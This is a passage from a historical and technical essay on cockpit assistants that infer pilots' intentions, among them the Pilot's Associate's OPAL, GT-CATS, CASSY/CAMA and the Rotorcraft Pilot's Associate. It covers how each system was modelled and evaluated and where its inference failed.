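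The gear-up landing is the difficult case to infer. Rouse and Hammer say it is an appropriate interpretation, for most aircraft, when at most one of the three landing gear works properly even after several attempts. An engineer has to turn "several" into a number. If he chooses three and the pilot intends to try a fourth time, OPAL will infer on the fourth retraction that the pilot has given up on lowering the wheels. But the same lever movement also fits another retry, since the wheels are still unlocked. The mistake would matter because the software could suppress the warning that the wheels are up if it infers that the pilot has chosen to land on the aircraft's belly.

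### Where the rules fail

Sometimes the evidence arrives too late. When the pilot lowers the gear for the second time, he may be completing a normal landing or he may be in the middle of a longer series of attempts. The answer depends on whether the wheels lock, and they take a few seconds to come down. One solution Rouse and Hammer offer is to delete the link between lowering the gear and the gear-cycle plan, so that lowering always counts as part of some landing. They add that the plan should be renamed, perhaps to "retract-and-retry", because "gear cycle" suggests that it includes both raising and lowering. The software uses only the links, but the name can mislead the engineer who draws them.

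In other cases, no evidence could distinguish between the explanations. Rouse and Hammer imagine an engineer adding a plan for a noise-abatement climb, which pilots fly to reduce noise for people near the airport. When the gear comes up, this climb looks the same as an ordinary one. They would merge the two into one plan with a setting for whether noise procedures are in use, so that OPAL would not have to select one before there was evidence to tell them apart.

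Inaction is harder still to interpret, because OPAL's search starts from an action. A pilot may leave the gear down after take-off because the hydraulics have failed and he intends to land at once. If he then flies too fast, his error is exceeding the speed limit for lowered gear, and a reminder to retract it would be useless. On an approach with damaged engines, he may put off lowering the gear until the last moment, because the drag would rule out a go-around. With failing hydraulics, he may lower it early, while he still can. And a pilot who had to blow the gear down with compressed air may fly a go-around without raising it, so OPAL would have no lever movement to interpret.

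The pilot can also know things the sensors don't detect. If the landing gear's lock indicator stays dark, he might fly past the control tower so someone can look at the wheels. If he then has reason to believe they are locked, he lands and keeps weight off the suspect wheel for as long as possible. Rouse and Hammer would let the interface issue a message in this case, as long as it didn't imply that he had made a mistake.

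A different failure occurs when the pilot drops a plan without replacing it, as people often do. The exclusion links deactivate an old plan only when an incompatible new one becomes active. If the pilot just stops making progress on a plan, the software has no action to interpret and no new plan to trigger an exclusion, so the abandoned plan stays active. It continues to take up space on the screens, and the software may count the next ambiguous action as support for it.

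Rouse and Hammer say another mechanism is needed for this. If it did not fit the existing inference program, an engineer would have to change the program's code, which they consider as difficult as adding a new function. A timer is the obvious candidate, but it would have to distinguish a plan the pilot has given up from one he has put aside while he deals with a missile, and the two can look identical for several minutes.

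Practice causes a different problem. When a pilot with healthy engines rehearses a low-thrust landing, the system should still infer that plan, because he will fly the approach the same way and need much of the same information. Lowering the gear with damaged engines may commit him to the landing, but during a rehearsal he can push the throttles forward and leave at any time, so advice that treats him as committed would be wrong. The inferred plan describes how he is flying, and the other modules still need the engine readings to determine whether the emergency is real.

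### Running a model of the pilot backwards

The McDonnell Aircraft and Texas Instruments team started instead from the human performance model that McCoy and Boys proposed to run backwards. When the model runs forwards, an event such as taking off creates a demand, such as retracting the landing gear. The simulated pilot ranks the demands in his short-term memory, finds tasks that would meet the most important ones, and performs the best one, which uses up time and attention and changes the situation.

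The backward version starts with an action by the real pilot and checks whether it fits a procedure he already seems to be carrying out. If it does, the program becomes more confident that he is following that procedure, and McCoy and Boys suggest expressing this confidence as a probability. If it doesn't, the earlier belief may be false, or he may have started another task in parallel. The program then infers the new task's purpose, the demands it would meet, and the situation that would have produced those demands.

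That last step lets the program check its inference. Suppose the pilot raises the gear and the program interprets this as the usual response to having just taken off, but the other modules report that the aircraft is on approach with an unlocked wheel. The deduced situation does not match the reported one, so the program has to reconsider its inference about the pilot's purpose. The search that Rouse and Hammer describe does not end with this kind of comparison. Its rules use the situation as the search works up from the action, and once they have fired, the interpretation stands until something displaces it.

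However, the check is weaker than it looks because the program already uses the mission context to choose between possible purposes. A purpose chosen to fit the reported situation will tend to imply that situation, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Running a calculation backwards also poses a mathematical problem, because it gives a single answer only if each result has a single cause. McCoy and Boys point out that one task can satisfy several demands and that several tasks can satisfy the same demand, so working backwards produces a set of candidates. They preferred if-then rules to a scoring formula for ranking demands, partly because rules can also be used in reverse, from the ranking to the situation, though this does not guarantee a single answer.

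The team took its task list from existing fighters, the F-15 and F/A-18, and acknowledged that the list did not reflect how the pilot and an associate would divide the work. A model based on it would predict that the pilot would do jobs the associate had already taken over. The team's 1988 paper reports no test of the idea. The team had only recently finished its system analysis and was starting on the design.

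The probabilistic prototype that Cooper and colleagues built for NASA did not need the reversal. A program of that kind can leave an ambiguous lever movement unresolved for a while, whereas OPAL's search had to choose a path or report a possible error.

### How a model falls short

The graph held what engineers had learned from pilots, though indirectly. According to Rouse and Hammer, the engineers fixed its basic structure first and then had pilots fill in paper forms that fitted it. The engineers had to restructure the result considerably to make it work, and they rarely asked the pilots whether the changes were suitable. Later they often did not write down the pilots' comments, so the corrected software was the only record. Rouse and Hammer defend this, saying that the original comments have little value compared with a working knowledge base, but it meant that a later reader could not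 check the graph against what the pilots had said.

The Pilot's Associate contained little information about individual pilots. Some pilots wanted many symbols on the head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's forward view, and others wanted almost none. Neither group could say why, so the engineers had no rule to write. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Rouse and colleagues that the system tailored its responses to a pilot's flying style. Pilots, cockpit designers and AI specialists met at a workshop in 1990. The proceedings, Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), record the more cautious view that pilots would adapt to the system for the near future, since no AI system could yet truly learn.

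Rouse and Hammer sorted the ways in which such a model can go wrong into ten types. Four concern the model itself:

| Limit | What is wrong | Landing-gear example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | A relationship is missing | There is no plan for an arrested landing, in which a hook on the aircraft catches a wire | Add the relationship |
| Inaccurate | The relationship is there but fits reality poorly | The rule for a normal landing uses a threshold of 2,000 feet, and the number is wrong | Adjust the value |
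| Incompatible | The model uses the wrong terms for the decision or the available data | The rule relies on altitude, a poor guide when the runway is on a plateau, instead of distance from the runway | Restate the model in better terms |
| Incorrect | The model represents the wrong thing | The rule detects a low-thrust landing from engine faults instead of the thrust in use | Replace the model |

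The remaining six categories concern inputs and outputs. Either can take a value that the designers did not anticipate, lack an element that matters, or include one that doesn't. These categories overlap. For example, a model that leaves out the wiring of the gear light is incomplete and also lacks an input. It will conclude with certainty that the wheels are unlocked when only the light is faulty.

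The sorting is useful because some repairs take much more work than others. Changing 2,000 feet to another number is quick, but discovering that altitude was the wrong thing to measure is much harder. Asking a pilot may not help, because the quantities he mentions when explaining his actions are not necessarily the best ones to use.

### A 37-minute test

Rouse and Hammer then looked for these limits in the Pilot's Associate itself. Their subject was a retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 hours in military aircraft. He sat in a simulator of a generic future fighter and watched a mission in which four such fighters escorted eight F-15E fighter-bombers to an enemy airbase. He spoke up whenever he disagreed with what the screens showed, and the experimenter also questioned him about displays that looked doubtful.

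The pilot could not fly the aircraft. A live run would have been several times slower than real time, a serious handicap because, according to Wright Laboratory, "real time" for a pilot means a second or two. So Rouse and Hammer used an earlier run in which engineers had saved the messages passing between the computers, and sent those messages to the displays at the original times.

The experimenter was to trace each disagreement back through the graph. If the pilot objected to a display, the experimenter would find the information requirement that had produced it, then the plan that had produced the requirement. If the pilot agreed that he had that plan but did not want the information, the link between the two was at fault. If he did not have the plan, the experimenter would continue back through the rules towards the action that had set off the inference.

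Rouse and Hammer found 22 problems in 37 minutes. Most came from missing models or inputs. Only one was a wrong parameter. The screen size was set slightly larger than the usable area, so a threat at the edge was only partly visible. Finding only one such error surprised them, because the knowledge base held more than 500 information requirements with five to ten parameters each, or at least 2,500 values. They took it as a good sign for the models that the engineers had built. The result supports that view only to a degree, because the replay used only some of those values, and the pilot could catch a wrong one only if it changed something he could see.

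The pilot was flying an escort mission, but the software could not represent his basic need to see the aircraft he was escorting. It could request the positions of threats but not of cooperating aircraft, so some of the F-15Es and fellow escorts were off the screen or barely on it. The software also could not represent his equally basic need to see the route ahead. When surface-to-air missile sites appeared on the map near his path, the display did not identify their type, because the designers had provided for that only when a site became active, such as by switching on its radar, or when the aircraft passed fairly close.

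The most dangerous case came late in the mission. The pilot had fired a radar-guided missile, and an enemy missile that homes on radar signals was approaching him. Turning off his radar would defeat the enemy missile, but his own missile needed that radar until it could guide itself. He therefore had to watch both missiles to decide when to turn the radar off. The central display zoomed in to show the incoming missile, and he could no longer see his own missile's progress. The software usually set the map's range by defensive needs alone, and its model treated attack and defence as independent.

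Tracing the links was of little use. The first steps worked, but the experimenter would then reach an information requirement that could not be expressed in the knowledge base. A search through the graph can find a bad link, but not a missing plan or need.

Rouse and Hammer identify two causes. First, engineers had built functions without building a decision about when to use them. For example, they had carefully considered whether the software should take over a task such as tuning a radio, but not whether it should tell the pilot each time it did so. The pilot found these announcements unnecessary. Second, many decisions rested on too few inputs. Rouse and Hammer suggest counting the inputs behind each decision and plotting the results as a rough measure of how mature a knowledge base is.

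### What the replay could not test

Rouse and Hammer stress that the test involved one pilot and one scenario. The pilot was an insider who knew the mission, the displays and the Pilot's Associate intimately. Even so, map changes puzzled him in two of the 22 entries, which Rouse and Hammer attribute to a need for training. At least six other entries repeat an earlier fault, so there are fewer than 22 distinct faults.

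A more serious weakness of the replay as a test of intent inference is that OPAL never had the expert's own actions to interpret. The recorded actions came from someone who was not an expert pilot and who had chosen displays to show off what the system could do. Some of the expert's complaints turned out to be about that person's choices. The test therefore shows a good deal about whether the displays suited the mission, but much less about whether OPAL could work out what a pilot wanted.

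One entry in the log records a failed inference. The software proposed a formation to the pilot without having worked out which formation he and his wingman were already in. It also used a name he did not recognise. The label on the screen suggested flying so close together that the two aircraft would appear as one on enemy radar, but the software's internal name referred to a bad-weather formation in which the second aircraft follows several miles behind.

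Rouse and Hammer point out that a pilot's acceptance of a display is weak evidence, because it shows only that no problem has appeared. They wanted to add queries that contradicted the knowledge base, such as offering the pilot a display that the graph implied he would not want. If he rejected it, his rejection would strongly support the graph. But they found such queries hard to devise during a mission, so the test was much better at finding faults than at showing that anything was right.

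### How planner and interpreter hid each other's errors

A plan could become active if OPAL inferred it from the pilot's actions, or if one of the planning modules proposed it and the pilot accepted. Both routes led to the same displays. Rouse and Hammer found that the two routes tended to hide each other's limitations.

When a pilot accepts the tactics planner's proposal to evade a missile, the evasion plan becomes active, and OPAL matches his hard turn to it at once. The search doesn't need the rules for recognising an evasion from the turn alone, so those rules might be wrong or missing without anyone noticing. The fault would show up only when he evaded on his own initiative, perhaps because the planner had been too slow. If the planner fails to propose an evasion and the pilot turns anyway, OPAL may infer the plan from the turn and bring up the right display, leaving an observer with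 no sign that the planner missed the missile.

This overlap helps a pilot in flight because one module makes up for the other, but a tester can learn little about either module from a correct screen. Rouse and Hammer say the ideal test would run the interface without input from the planners, which their recording did not allow.

### Limits that no test removes

Besides reporting faults, Rouse and Hammer argue that modelling limits are unavoidable and that no method, simple or complex, can guarantee that an intelligent system is free of their effects. They reason that any model rests on a finite sample of data, that its designers may have picked the wrong variables or assumed the wrong structure, and that several different models may fit the same observations equally well. Testing cannot provide the guarantee either, because people design tests around the conditions they have thought of. An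 independent team would think of other conditions but would also miss some.

It is hard to dispute that nobody can be sure a list of what pilots need to see is complete, but it does not follow that any particular fault was unavoidable. Someone listing what an escort pilot needs to see would have put the escorted aircraft near the top. Most of the faults in the log are similar, easy to understand and mostly easy to describe once an expert has pointed at the screen.

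Rouse and Hammer therefore proposed certifying how a system was developed instead of the system itself. An authority could confirm that the system had gone through a particular design and evaluation process, without promising that it was free of problems. Ideally the software would also detect its own modelling errors in flight, but they considered that beyond the state of the art.

They also proposed that testing should continue for as long as new types of problem appear, which they expected would mean some testing throughout a system's life. By this rule, they had no reason to stop after their own replay, because the overlapping labels and the pilot's lost view of his missile were both logged in its last ninety seconds.

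## Following crews against procedures and detecting errors, 1987 to 2003

When OPAL marked an action as a possible error, it did not determine whether the pilot had slipped, changed his mind or adopted a plan missing from the graph. Software has more information about what an airline crew is expected to do, because crews follow published procedures and air traffic controllers' instructions. If a crew deviates from a procedure, software can identify the procedure but still has to infer whether the crew meant to deviate.

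An early aid by Hammer, Rouse and Rouse, reviewed by Callantine and colleagues, compared a crew's actions with scripts of flight procedures. It dimmed each step on a screen as the crew completed it, and sorted actions into correct, omitted and inexplicable. The engineers used recordings of four two-person crews flying a simulated twin-engine aircraft in one normal flight and two emergencies. Compared with paper checklists, the computer version nearly eliminated procedural errors. The label "inexplicable", like OPAL's "possible error", meant only that the software had found no match.

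### Predicting from the top, matching from the bottom

Christine Mitchell, an engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began with control rooms. Her operator function model is a network that describes what a person supervising complicated equipment should attend to. It divides broad functions into subfunctions, then tasks, then single actions. Conditions on the links between activities determine when an activity starts or ends, such as when the equipment develops a fault or another task is completed. These conditions identify a set of plausible activities instead of one correct next step, and several activities can run at once.

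Her group first turned the model into working software in 1986. The program, OFMspert (operator function model expert system), followed people controlling a simulated NASA satellite ground station. Its interpreting component worked from the top down by using the state of the equipment to list the functions and tasks the operator should currently be handling. It also worked from the bottom up by recording each action as it happened and linking it to every task the action could support.

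When a piece of equipment fails, OFMspert posts the task of replacing it. When the operator enters a command to bring in a substitute, the program links the command to that task, then checks that the substitute is available and that the steps are in an acceptable order. If the operator mistakenly picks a substitute already in use, the program can identify both what he was trying to do and why the command won't do it.

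OPAL stopped at the first active plan it reached, whereas OFMspert kept all the links between an action and the tasks it might serve, so an early misreading was less likely to distort later interpretations. This made its answers vaguer, because linking one action to three tasks does not establish which of them the operator had in mind.

Jones, Mitchell and Rubin tested OFMspert's interpretations of operators' actions by comparing them first with an expert's analysis of each individual action, and then with the intentions operators described as they worked. Callantine and colleagues report that OFMspert explained many kinds of action well but did worse when operators browsed through display pages. This is unsurprising, because opening a page changes nothing in the equipment and can serve almost any task.

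The group then added the ability to carry out tasks and called the result ALLY. One controller working with ALLY performed about as well as a team of two people, with no significant difference between them. This is encouraging, though it doesn't show that the two arrangements are equally good.

The first attempt to move from the control room to the cockpit went badly. It used a Boeing 727, whose pilots navigated with conventional instruments and made small, continuous adjustments. A model built from separate states, with definite transitions between them, represented this kind of flying poorly. The next attempt used an aircraft whose pilots navigated mostly by pressing switches.

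### Following pilots through autopilot modes

That aircraft was the Boeing 757/767, two closely related airliners with screens in place of many dials. Their automatic flight system had 25 modes: eight for turning, ten for pitch and seven for engine thrust. To climb, a pilot could use vertical navigation, which follows a profile programmed into the flight computer; flight level change, which climbs quickly to an altitude the pilot has set; or a mode that holds a rate of climb the pilot chooses.

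Pilots sometimes lost track of what these modes were doing. They prepared a mode but forgot to engage it, or forgot to dial in a lower altitude, so the aircraft did not begin its programmed descent. A program that inferred which mode the pilot was trying to use could catch such omissions.

The Georgia Tech Crew Activity Tracking System (GT-CATS), later called CATS, was meant to supply that knowledge. Todd Callantine developed it with Mitchell and NASA's Everett Palmer. It received the aircraft's position and motion, the autopilot and flight computer settings, the pilot's switch presses, and the controller's instructions (clearances).

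GT-CATS stored the flight plan as a series of limits, such as a speed and altitude to reach by a certain point. A new clearance temporarily overrode only the limits it affected. The program compared the limits with the aircraft's current state and generated simple statements, for example that the heading was outside limits or that the programmed route did not match the clearance. It used these statements to determine which activities in the model to predict.

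The model ran from the phase of flight down to functions, then modes, then tasks and single actions. Callantine and colleagues required everything above the level of modes to follow unambiguously from the situation. If the controller had cleared the aircraft to climb, for example, the pilot had to climb, and the program only had to work out which plan the pilot had chosen for doing so. Because the controller supplied the goal, the program avoided most of the difficulty that OPAL faced.

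In one logged flight, for example, the aircraft was holding 5,000 feet when the controller told the pilot to turn left to a heading of 290 degrees and climb to 10,000 feet. GT-CATS predicted that he would dial in the new heading and altitude and press the vertical navigation switch. It also predicted that he would check the mode labels on his display, although it could not detect whether he looked at them.

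The pilot set the heading and pressed the switch. About half a minute after the clearance, he had still not set the altitude, and GT-CATS reported the action missing. The omission mattered because the aircraft was still level at 5,000 feet, and vertical navigation will not engage until the pilot selects an altitude different from the current one. There was little doubt about what the pilot was trying to do, and the useful inference was that he had left out a step.

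### Revising the explanation afterwards

Pilots often have a good reason to use a mode other than the predicted one. Flight level change, for example, can get an aircraft to its new altitude faster than the more economical programmed climb. Flagging every such choice would annoy pilots, so GT-CATS waited before assessing an unexpected action.

After the delay, GT-CATS looked for places in the model where the same action supported a different mode. If the situation had allowed that mode at any point since the action, GT-CATS dropped its predictions for the original mode and recorded the action as part of the alternative. If it found no such mode, it flagged a possible error. The delay also gave the pilot time to perform predicted actions before the program reported them missing.

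Later in the logged flight, the pilot dialled in an altitude that did not match his clearance. GT-CATS matched the action to its prediction but immediately recorded the value as wrong, because it could compare the number with the clearance without waiting. It then predicted a correction, which the pilot made. After the next clearance, he switched to flight level change, although the program had predicted that he would stay in vertical navigation. GT-CATS first treated the switch press and his speed setting as unexpected, then reinterpreted both as supporting the new mode.

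GT-CATS did not calculate odds, but its rules treated a different altitude as a mistake and a different mode as a choice. Some invented figures show the logic. Suppose that out of 1,000 clearances, pilots misdial the altitude five times and deliberately set another value once. A mismatch is then five times as likely to be a mistake as a choice. Suppose that in the same 1,000 cases, they press the wrong mode switch five times but deliberately pick an alternative mode 300 times. An unexpected mode is then sixty times as likely to be a choice as a mistake.

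Theorists later proved that an observer cannot tell error from preference by behaviour alone. GT-CATS could work despite this limit because its designers had already decided what a competent crew might do in each situation.

Those assumptions can also make the program accept actions too readily. In the logged flight, the pilot pressed the vertical navigation switch a second time when that mode was already on. GT-CATS had not predicted this, but its revision process accepted the press because it could support vertical navigation. Callantine and colleagues call the action unnecessary. The pilot may have pressed the switch out of habit, or because he did not realise that the mode was on. That kind of confusion was one of the reasons for building the program.

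Waiting 30 seconds also delays warnings about real errors. During part of this flight the aircraft was climbing at about 3,400 feet a minute, so it would gain about 1,700 feet in that time. A shorter delay would produce earlier warnings, but more of them would come when the pilot was about to press the right switch anyway.

### Ten pilots and fifty flights

The formal evaluation used ten airline pilots qualified on the 757/767, two captains and eight first officers. They had flown the type for an average of 3.2 years. Five other pilots, who knew the aims of the study, had already tried out the simulator and scenarios. Each of the ten flew a training flight and then five test flights in a session of about four and a half hours, while GT-CATS followed their actions live.

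The simulator reproduced the displays and flight automation on three computer monitors, and the pilots worked the switches with a mouse. During each flight they received a series of clearances written to make them use different automation modes. Some called for leaving the programmed route, slowing down or stopping a descent because of other traffic. The experimenters left out clearances that would require reprogramming the flight computer, because the simulator could not process the more complex entries.

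Callantine and colleagues concluded that GT-CATS effectively predicted and interpreted the pilots' actions in real time. Their follow-up included changing the model to explain heading adjustments and altitude settings. Engineers can make such changes quickly once they have seen what pilots do, but each change also widens the range of behaviour that the program classifies as normal.

Mitchell's 1994 *Human-Centered Design of Human-Computer-Human Dialogs in Aerospace Systems* described a stricter test of GT-CATS's interpretations than the finished study used. Fifteen pilots were to explain aloud why they changed modes, and the program's output had to agree closely with their explanations. The finished study still asked pilots to explain actions whose purpose was not obvious, but it scored the program mainly against the automation. If a pilot pressed a switch and the corresponding mode engaged,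 the action was counted as supporting that mode.

This removed much of the need for expert opinion and gave the experimenters an objective record to score against, but it also narrowed the test. If a pilot reached for one switch but pressed another, and the mode that engaged happened to be acceptable, the program's explanation of his action would count as correct even though he never meant to use that mode. The evaluation is therefore better evidence of how well GT-CATS followed what pilots did with the automation than of whether it could detect actions they did not intend.

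The test of OPAL on a small industrial process had come closer to asking operators about their intentions. The experimenters periodically showed each operator a statement of a plan or goal and asked for a yes or no. Some statements came from OPAL and others were random, and operators agreed with OPAL's reliably more often. Random statements are a good safeguard against people who agree with anything, but the questions interrupt the work, and seeing a goal on the screen may make an operator think of it.

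A correct sequence of switch presses can also hide poor monitoring. Mitchell describes a trial in which five pilots moving to computerised cockpits used a training program for the vertical navigation mode. They learned the required actions well but were less good at identifying which displays would confirm that the mode was working as intended. GT-CATS would have classed their switch presses as correct, but it would have had no evidence of whether they were monitoring the right displays.

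### The German assistants and their reference pilot

Reiner Onken's group at the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich built two cockpit assistants on related principles. CASSY (Cockpit Assistant System) was for airline pilots, and CAMA (Crew Assistant Military Aircraft) was for military transport crews, who fly ordinary air routes for part of a mission and then fly low over hostile territory to drop their cargo. The group developed CAMA with the companies DaimlerChrysler Aerospace and ESG and the German aerospace centre, DLR.

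GT-CATS mainly supplied an interpretation that other software could use. The German systems were complete assistants, so they also had to respond to the deviations they interpreted. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes how CAMA did this. The system first worked out what it expected the pilot to do, using a normative model of flying based on handbooks and air traffic regulations and an adaptive model of the individual pilot's habits.

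The adaptive model addresses a problem that the engineers of the Pilot's Associate had mostly left alone. If a captain always slows down earlier than the handbook requires, a purely normative system will detect the same deviation every time. An assistant with a record of his habits can ignore that deviation, and may detect when he departs from his own routine. But it should not learn to expect a skipped check because a pilot regularly skips it, so somebody has to decide which habits the software may learn.

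When the pilot's behaviour differed from what was expected, CAMA classed the difference as an error or an intent, based on the mission's objectives and the goals in the flight plan. The pilot could state these by voice, touch screen or switches, or CAMA could infer them from what he was doing.

If CAMA classified the pilot's behavior as an error, it warned him and proposed a correction. If it classified the behavior as a change of intent, it changed its own plan to match his. Lenz and Onken call this implicit communication, because the pilot could respond to a new situation without explaining himself to the computer.

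Other parts of CAMA, which did not depend on the classification, checked continuously for terrain and other traffic and could propose an escape path. These checks matter because a pilot may intend to turn right without realizing that another aircraft is there, and an assistant that looked only for unintended actions would accept the turn.

### Trials in the simulator and in the air

Ten German Air Force transport pilots flew CAMA in a simulator in November 1997 and May 1998. Each flew a full transport mission three times, for a total of thirty missions. They followed a normal air route to a corridor into hostile territory, flew low past surface-to-air missile sites, dropped their load and returned by another corridor.

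The experimenters kept changing the situation by adding bad weather, crossing traffic, new missile sites and redirections by controllers, and by closing some landing sites. CAMA could calculate a new low-level route in a few seconds, and the pilot could accept, modify or reject it.

Afterwards the pilots rated statements on a scale from 1, the best, to 7, including that they had always understood CAMA's actions and that it had made them aware of their own faults. According to Lenz and Onken, the pilots judged that CAMA increased flight safety, mission efficiency and the crew's chances of survival. The pilots were experienced, flew complete missions and needed little time to learn the system, all of which counts in CAMA's favour.

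Pilots' ratings can show whether warnings seemed helpful or unjustified, but they are a poor way to find out how often CAMA confused errors with intentions. A pilot cannot report an error that neither he nor the software noticed, and if CAMA mistook a slip for a new plan, he may have seen nothing unusual. To count such cases, an assessor would have to go through the recording and establish what the pilot had intended at each deviation. The group also analysed recorded data and eye movements, which gave it evidence that did not rest on the pilots' opinions.

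Both systems flew in ATTAS, a DLR research aircraft. Onken (1999), in *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA*, reports extensive simulator tests of both and a successful field test of CASSY. In March 2000, experienced air force transport pilots tested CAMA in flight on both normal and low-level route segments. The flights showed that the assistants could work outside the laboratory. Putting one into airline service would have been harder, and Callantine and colleagues mention that the cost estimates for certifying CASSY included a complete redesign of the cockpit automation.

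### Leaving the route near a storm

Suppose a thunderstorm lies 40 miles ahead of an airliner following its programmed route. The pilot dials in a heading 20 degrees to the right and presses the heading-select switch, so the autopilot follows that heading instead of the route. This hypothetical example applies the rules of both GT-CATS and CAMA to the same turn.

If the controller has already approved the turn, the clearance overrides the route, so GT-CATS predicts that the pilot will use heading select and set a new heading, and his actions match. The program is more useful after the storm, when the controller clears the aircraft back to its route. GT-CATS then predicts that the pilot will rearm the mode that follows the route. If he forgets, the aircraft will continue on its present heading, and the program will report the missing action.

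Now suppose the pilot turns first and calls the controller afterwards. The stored clearance still requires the original route, and the new heading is outside its limits. GT-CATS receives no weather data, so it cannot infer the reason for the turn. If the controller approves the turn before the program reconsiders the action, heading select becomes a valid mode and the program can explain the switch press. If a busy frequency delays approval beyond that point, GT-CATS will flag a possible error.

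The flag would correctly identify a departure from the clearance but would be wrong about the pilot's intent. He left his cleared route on purpose, though this may bring him near other traffic. A good message would remind him that he has no clearance for the turn. A message that he had selected the wrong mode would send him looking for a mistake he had not made.

CAMA takes the weather into account when it assesses the situation. If a pilot turns off the planned route, contrary to what CAMA's models predict, it compares the turn with the goals of the flight. Turning away from a storm while still heading for the destination fits those goals, so CAMA would probably class the turn as intentional. It would then update the flight plan so that the arrival time, fuel forecast and path back to the route accounted for the detour. If the weather data showed clear air ahead and the new heading didn't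 serve the flight's goals, CAMA would more likely class the turn as an error and propose going back.

CAMA's extra knowledge also gives it more ways to be wrong. If the pilot turns to avoid a new storm cell that is missing from the data, CAMA will warn him about a justified turn. The pilot may also turn right by mistake after the controller has told him to turn left. If the right turn happens to lead round the storm, it looks like a sensible detour, and an assistant that has not registered the controller's instruction could adapt its plan to the mistake.

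Mistaking a pilot's error for a change of plan is worse than warning him needlessly. A needless warning takes some of the pilot's attention, but he can dismiss it. If the assistant accepts a mistaken heading as the new plan, it judges his later actions against that heading and no longer detects the error. It would be reasonable to require stronger evidence for changing the plan than for issuing a warning. But if the threshold for changing the plan is too high, the assistant will keep warning pilots about things they meant to do, and they will learn to ignore it.

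Showing the pilot the inferred plan would help. Mitchell's group had tried something similar for satellite controllers with GT-MOCA, an assistant that displayed the activities it expected of them and let them inspect the model. Performance improved, and the controllers liked it. In the storm case, a short line on the display showing that the route now passed north of the weather would be enough for a pilot who had been told to pass south to notice the mismatch. Pilots had asked for something like this. At a 1994 workshop whose proceedings Wright Laboratory published, aircrew said they would accept an electronic crew member if it gave them no surprises and they remained in charge.

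### What procedures supply, and what happens without them

Procedures help a program infer intent because the airline and the controller have already specified much of what the crew will do. The flight plan and clearances state where the aircraft should go. Training narrows the ways a crew will fly it there, although practice varies slightly between airlines. The autopilot records which method they chose. Callantine and colleagues therefore limit their approach to systems where the software has access to the state of the equipment, the operator's goals and the standard procedures. In fighter combat, the software often has access only to the state of the equipment.

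A crew that smells smoke may turn towards the nearest airport and descend before calling the controller. The aircraft's heading and altitude are then wrong, and its speed may be too. A program that judges each action separately will find several possible errors. Taken together, the same actions are strong evidence that the crew have adopted a new plan, because two trained pilots are unlikely to make that many unrelated mistakes at once and have them all lead towards a runway.

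An altitude that differs from the clearance is probably a slip on a normal flight, which justifies a warning, but it is probably deliberate when there is smoke on board. Software that does not detect the smoke will still treat such deviations as mistakes, and will interrupt the crew most often when they have the least time to read its messages.

Lenz and Onken expected crews to depart from CAMA's proposals at times because of factors its designers had not considered. CAMA would then restart its cycle of assessment and planning from what the crew had done. This lets the software adjust to the crew's new goal, but only if its model can represent that goal. If the model doesn't include diverting because of smoke, for example, restarting will only produce another poor explanation of the crew's actions.

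The problem remained after these projects ended. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (Künzel and Schulte, 2023) still describes assistants that depend on a predefined plan and can no longer help when unforeseen changes make the plan obsolete. Whether the crew are diverting, avoiding weather or lost, they need to stay clear of the ground and other aircraft and have enough fuel to reach a runway. Even without a plan to follow, an assistant that cannot explain a crew's actions can keep checking those things and stop correcting the crew against a procedure they have abandoned.

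## The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, 1993 to 1999

Attack helicopter crews work partly like airline pilots and partly like fighter pilots. The Army plans their procedures in detail and trains crews to follow them, but an unexpected enemy can make the plan useless within seconds. Crews then fall back on another trained procedure, such as "actions on contact", the drill for running into the enemy without warning. Their intent should therefore be easier to infer than a fighter pilot's, because a crew that abandons its plan will probably switch to a drill that engineers can describe in advance.

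Miller and Hannen relied on these well-rehearsed procedures when they designed the cockpit interface of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the Army's successor to the Air Force programme. Merkel (1987), in *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate*, had considered how the technology might suit a helicopter while the Air Force's contractors were still preparing their simulations. The Army's programme began in 1993 under an 80-million-dollar contract. Miller and Hannen called it the Army's largest research and development commitment at the time. Boeing led the team, which included Honeywell, where Miller worked.

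The helicopter had two pilots, so the software had to track what each was doing. It also had to follow the cockpit's strict display conventions. Pilots need to recognise a page at a glance, so Miller and Hannen designed the software to choose among familiar pages and symbols rather than compose a new screen for each situation, as some experimental office software of the period did. They also accepted that a crew might sometimes have to give up some flexibility, and even some autonomy, to react faster.

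### The equipment and the decision aid

The system had two parts. The Advanced Mission Equipment Package supplied sophisticated sensors, radios and targeting systems, each built for a single function. The Cognitive Decision Aiding System (CDAS), a layer above it, combined those functions with a model of the crew's tasks, and the helicopter had an associate only when CDAS was switched on.

CDAS resembled the Air Force design in outline, with a program to merge incoming reports (data fusion), assessment programs and planners. Its six planners each made suggestions in one area: routes, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance. The Cockpit Information Manager, or CIM, decided how to present all of this to the crew.

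The split between equipment and decision aid also helped with testing, because the Army's design let engineers keep the better sensors and remove only CDAS. If engineers compare an old cockpit with one that has both better sensors and an associate, they can't tell which of the two helped.

### How the task network followed the crew

The Army's system used a task network instead of the Air Force system's plan-goal graph. The network contained every task the crew could perform in the helicopter and alternative ways of performing each one. Tailoring it to the mission before take-off gave the software a list of the tasks the crew was expected to perform.

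Each task had conditions for starting and finishing. Some depended on what the pilots did, and others on the state of the helicopter or the battlefield, which the software kept in a shared record called the Context Model. For example, reaching a certain point on the route might complete the task of flying in and start the task of observing the target area. The network checked these conditions continuously so that it could sort tasks into those in progress, still to come and already done.

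These conditions are enough while the crew follow the plan. The Crew Intent Estimator handled cases where they departed from it. It compared the pilots' actions and outside events with the mission plan, and used information about the goals and side effects of tasks to determine whether the crew were still following it. If they seemed to be attempting something else, it could revise the network to include the new tasks, and every program that used the network would then work from the revised version.

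An action's side effects can suggest a task the pilot isn't performing. A pilot who turns hard to miss a power line also leaves his route and changes his exposure to any enemy nearby. Software that didn't account for the power line could mistake the turn for an attempt to evade an enemy.

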